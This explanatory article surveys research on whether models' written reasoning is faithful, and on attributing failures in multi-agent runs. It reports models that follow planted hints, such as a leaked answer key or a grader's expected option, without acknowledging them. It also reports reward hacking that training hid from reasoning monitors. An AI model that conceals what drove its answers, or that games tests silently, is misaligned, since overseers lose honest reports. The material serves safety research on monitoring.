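A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a process in which the prompt shapes the steps and the steps determine the answer. If the prompt also affects the answer directly, the reasoning is unfaithful, and the steps can look plausible, and even fit the answer, without having produced it.

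Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by damaging those steps. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains short and added mistakes to them, and *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that the models could still reach the right answer. That suggests the answer didn't depend on the steps, though a model might have noticed an added mistake and worked around it.

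Another test plants a hint:

1. The model answers a question normally.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. If its answer changes to that option, the researchers assume that the hint caused the change.
4. A person or another model then reads the steps to see whether they mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. Their hints included a suggested answer from a supposed expert and worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The hints changed the models' answers but did not appear in the explanations.

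Those models had no special training in reasoning, but in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models that did. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's steps acknowledged it only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. The unfaithful chains, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long explanation can still be incomplete.

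Young then ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. The last column of the table gives the percentage of changed answers whose steps openly relied on the hint, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

| What the hint claims | Answers it changed | Steps acknowledged it (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
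| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 |

The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7 percent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The number of parameters a model used explained very little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its 2025 result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and the judge's broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the increase. These percentages therefore depend heavily on how researchers run the test.

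The definition of faithfulness can greatly change the measured rate. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale words and asked a panel of models about the remaining cases. For the professor hint, this method counted 97.3 percent of chains as faithful, while the judge counted 53.9 percent. The steps apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often presented the answer as the result of separate reasoning. The mention still gives someone looking for errors something to check.

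Some of the changes may also have had nothing to do with the hint. Young tried a sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to first place, and it changed only 186 answers. If about that many of the 650 changes in the first row happened for other reasons, excluding them would raise the acknowledgment rate from 35.5 percent to about 50 percent. The same correction would barely affect the last row.

A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the private reasoning but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A user or another agent that received only the answer would have missed most of these signs.

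Unfaithful steps also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on ordinary questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two questions when those answers can't both be true. If a model answers yes to both "Did the second company change its chief executive before the fourth?" and "Did the fourth company change its chief executive before the second?", at least one set of supporting steps must be wrong, even if each looks sensible alone. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones but were still not entirely faithful.

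### When the model has to write the steps

Emmons and colleagues at Google replied in 2025 that these tests use hints that are too easy. A model can copy an answer from the metadata without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint. If following the hint takes a long calculation, the model has to write the calculation down, where a reader can see it.

A simplified hint of this kind might give the answer as the option whose number is the remainder when 7 × 13 + 4 is divided by 4. The remainder is 3, so the hint points to option C. A model could solve this example without writing out any steps, but it would have to write out the intermediate results for a harder expression.

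Emmons and colleagues tested only Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models from six families. For each model they used 60 science questions it could usually answer without a hint. They measured how often the model followed the hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same wrong option without a hint, to correct for changes that would have happened anyway.

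With simple hints, all eleven models followed the hints more often than chance would explain, and GPT-5.5 did so without mentioning them in its written steps on an extra 38 percent of questions. With complex hints, that figure fell to 5 percent for GPT-5.5, or about three questions in 60, and was close to zero for most other models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but it nearly always mentioned them in its steps.

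This supports Emmons and colleagues' argument, but Dhoot and colleagues point out another possible explanation. Some models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't work them out, or because writing out the calculation made them less willing to use the result. In either case, the models would rarely follow a hint without mentioning it, but this would be weaker evidence about whether their written steps are complete.

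Models also differ in which tasks are too hard for them to do without writing steps. Dhoot and colleagues compared how accurately each model worked out a hint when it could write steps and when it had to answer at once. For multiplying large numbers, writing steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points but Opus 4.8's by no more than 12. As models improve, they can do more without writing steps, so a task that once forced a model to show its working may no longer do so.

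Changes in model design could have the same effect. The argument relies on the fixed number of layers per token described earlier, but a model with "recurrent depth" can pass its internal results through some of the same layers several times before it writes a token. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use this technique. A reader can inspect less of a model's reasoning when more of it happens this way.

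Even when a model could have worked out a hint silently, it usually did so in the text. The rate of silent following never exceeded 30 percent for any combination of model and type of hint. But no one had instructed these models to hide anything, and training could change this behavior.

The written steps are therefore more useful for finding mistakes in long reasoning than for finding the reasons behind a quick choice. If a model adds up ten figures and gets the seventh wrong, a reader can probably find the line with the mistake. But if it counts a December announcement as a change of chief executive because the user seemed to expect that, the steps may give only a reasonable-sounding argument for counting announcements, without mentioning the user's expectation.

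### How training can hide a shortcut

Reinforcement learning rewards the result, so a model may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without completing the task, such as writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. Developers can often spot this because the model writes about the shortcut in its reasoning. Penalising such reasoning to discourage shortcuts can teach the model to keep taking them without writing about them.

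*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and "not part of any production model", so it did not train Gemini 4 Argon. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. In a similar run where the scoring could not see the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence.

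Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a period at the start of the run and 1,260 (26 percent more) in a similar period at the end. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 112 to about 459, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. The 61 percent drop is much larger because it measures how often words related to shortcuts appeared, and the model may have mentioned each shortcut more briefly. A developer who counted those words would have concluded that the problem had more than halved when it had grown.

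Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But models can leave things out of their reasoning even when it isn't penalised. In the 2025 Anthropic study, models trained by reinforcement learning on results alone learned to exploit hints for reward, but they mentioned the hints in their steps less than 2 percent of the time.

Dhoot and colleagues looked for the stage at which concealment begins by testing four versions of the open model OLMo-3, saved at different points in its training. After training on example answers, the model followed simple hints most often but was also most open about it. It often worked out the right answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and wrote that it would follow the hint anyway. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some answers over others, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to argue for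 the hinted answer as if it had reached that answer itself. The final stage, reinforcement learning, reduced hint-following further without restoring the openness. The study covered one family of models, so other training methods may have different effects.

### Finding the step that broke a team's run

Chen and colleagues found with OrchestraBench that when a team of agents fails, retrying often repeats the fault. A developer therefore needs to find the cause. Failure attribution is the task of identifying which agent, at which step, made a run fail. This is difficult because the visible problem may appear long after its cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the two in its definitions.

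Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps change accordingly, would have made the failed run succeed. If several mistakes qualify, they attribute the failure to the earliest.

Suppose a worker misreads the press release about the fourth company at step 9, the supervisor accepts the report at step 14, and the wrong name appears in the answer at step 20. Correcting either step 9 or step 14 would have prevented the wrong answer, so under this rule the failure is attributed to the worker at step 9. Under the definition in TraceElephant, a later benchmark, it would be attributed to the supervisor at step 14 if the supervisor was responsible for checking reports, because the team could still have recovered until then. Both answers are reasonable, but a developer would try to improve the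 worker's reading in the first case and the supervisor's checking in the second.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 systems, including Magentic-One. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The researchers had GPT-4o try to find the decisive mistake in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or by repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained it.

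*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from three systems. Who&When records what each agent wrote, while TraceElephant also records what each agent read, its instructions and the design of the system. The table gives the percentage of correct identifications. The Who&When figures are averages over tests that provided the correct answer to the task and tests that did not, while the TraceElephant figures are from tests that provided it.

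| Benchmark and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Who&When, whole log at once | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Who&When, one step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 |
| Who&When, repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54 | 17 |
| TraceElephant, full record | 65.9 | 30.3 |
| TraceElephant, full record and reruns | 66.7 | 33.3 |

On Who&When, models were far better than chance at identifying the agent that caused a failure, but barely better than chance at identifying the step where it happened. Reading the whole log helped them identify the agent, probably because they could compare all the agents' behaviour, but it also made them more likely to miss the exact step. Accuracy was lower on longer logs, and on runs of 93 to 130 steps all three methods almost never found the right step.

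The full record nearly doubled accuracy for the step. The comparison is fair because both figures come from the same runs. In the last row, the system also reran parts of the task with a suspected mistake corrected, which improved accuracy a little further. Without the correct answer to the task, which is the more realistic case, accuracy with the full record was 59.1 percent for the agent and 26.1 percent for the step.

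Early mistakes are the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, most decisive mistakes happened near the beginning of a run, often when the Orchestrator planned the work or chose an agent. The method found the right step for only 8 percent of mistakes in the first third, compared with 52 percent in the last third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until several agents have acted on it, while a late mistake often leaves an error message or an obvious contradiction.

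These results may understate how useful the records are. A developer doesn't always need the exact step, and on Magentic-One's runs in Who&When, a model that read the whole log at once came within five steps of it 43 percent of the time. Patterns over many runs are also easier to find than the cause of one failure. All three methods correctly identified WebSurfer, the browser agent, as the agent that made decisive mistakes most often. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

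Perfect scores aren't a realistic goal, because the experts also disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, TraceElephant's labellers initially scored 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step. A failed run may also have several causes, so *ASCon* (2026) defines the task as finding every faulty agent, the steps where each went wrong and the kind of mistake.

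### What each kind of record leaves out

A single model's transcript has the advantage of keeping all the written reasoning in one place and in order. But it can omit something that influenced the answer, and reading more carefully won't recover that. A developer who suspects such an influence has to test it as the hint studies do, by removing it from the prompt and running the question again.

A debate transcript can make imitation look like independent agreement. A debater that reads a peer's answer is in much the same position as a model that reads a professor's opinion, and models acknowledged social hints of that kind least in their written steps. If the debater adopts the answer and then writes its own argument for it, as OLMo-3 did with hints, the transcript appears to contain a second independent argument. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested it with debaters'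 messages, but it fits the evidence of conformity described earlier.

Suppose two of three debaters count the fifth company's December announcement as a change of chief executive, and the third doesn't. In the second round, the third debater changes its answer and explains why announcements should count. Someone reading only the final round finds three arguments for the same conclusion. The first-round answers show that only two agents reached it independently, so a system should keep those answers.

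In a supervised team, the missing information is usually in a worker's own record, which the supervisor doesn't see. The supervisor may then look like a poor checker only because it never had the evidence. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) makes the same point about human code reviewers, who can seem ineffective because the interface hides what they need to see.

A developer who investigates later can open the worker's record if the system saved it. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested how much such records help by removing different parts of those in TraceElephant. Without the agents' instructions and the system's design, accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell from 30 to 23 percent. Without what each agent had read, it fell to 19 percent. They also estimate that in at least 21 percent of the Who&When failures, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from the agents'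 outputs alone. For example, those outputs may not show whether a worker misread the press release or never received it.
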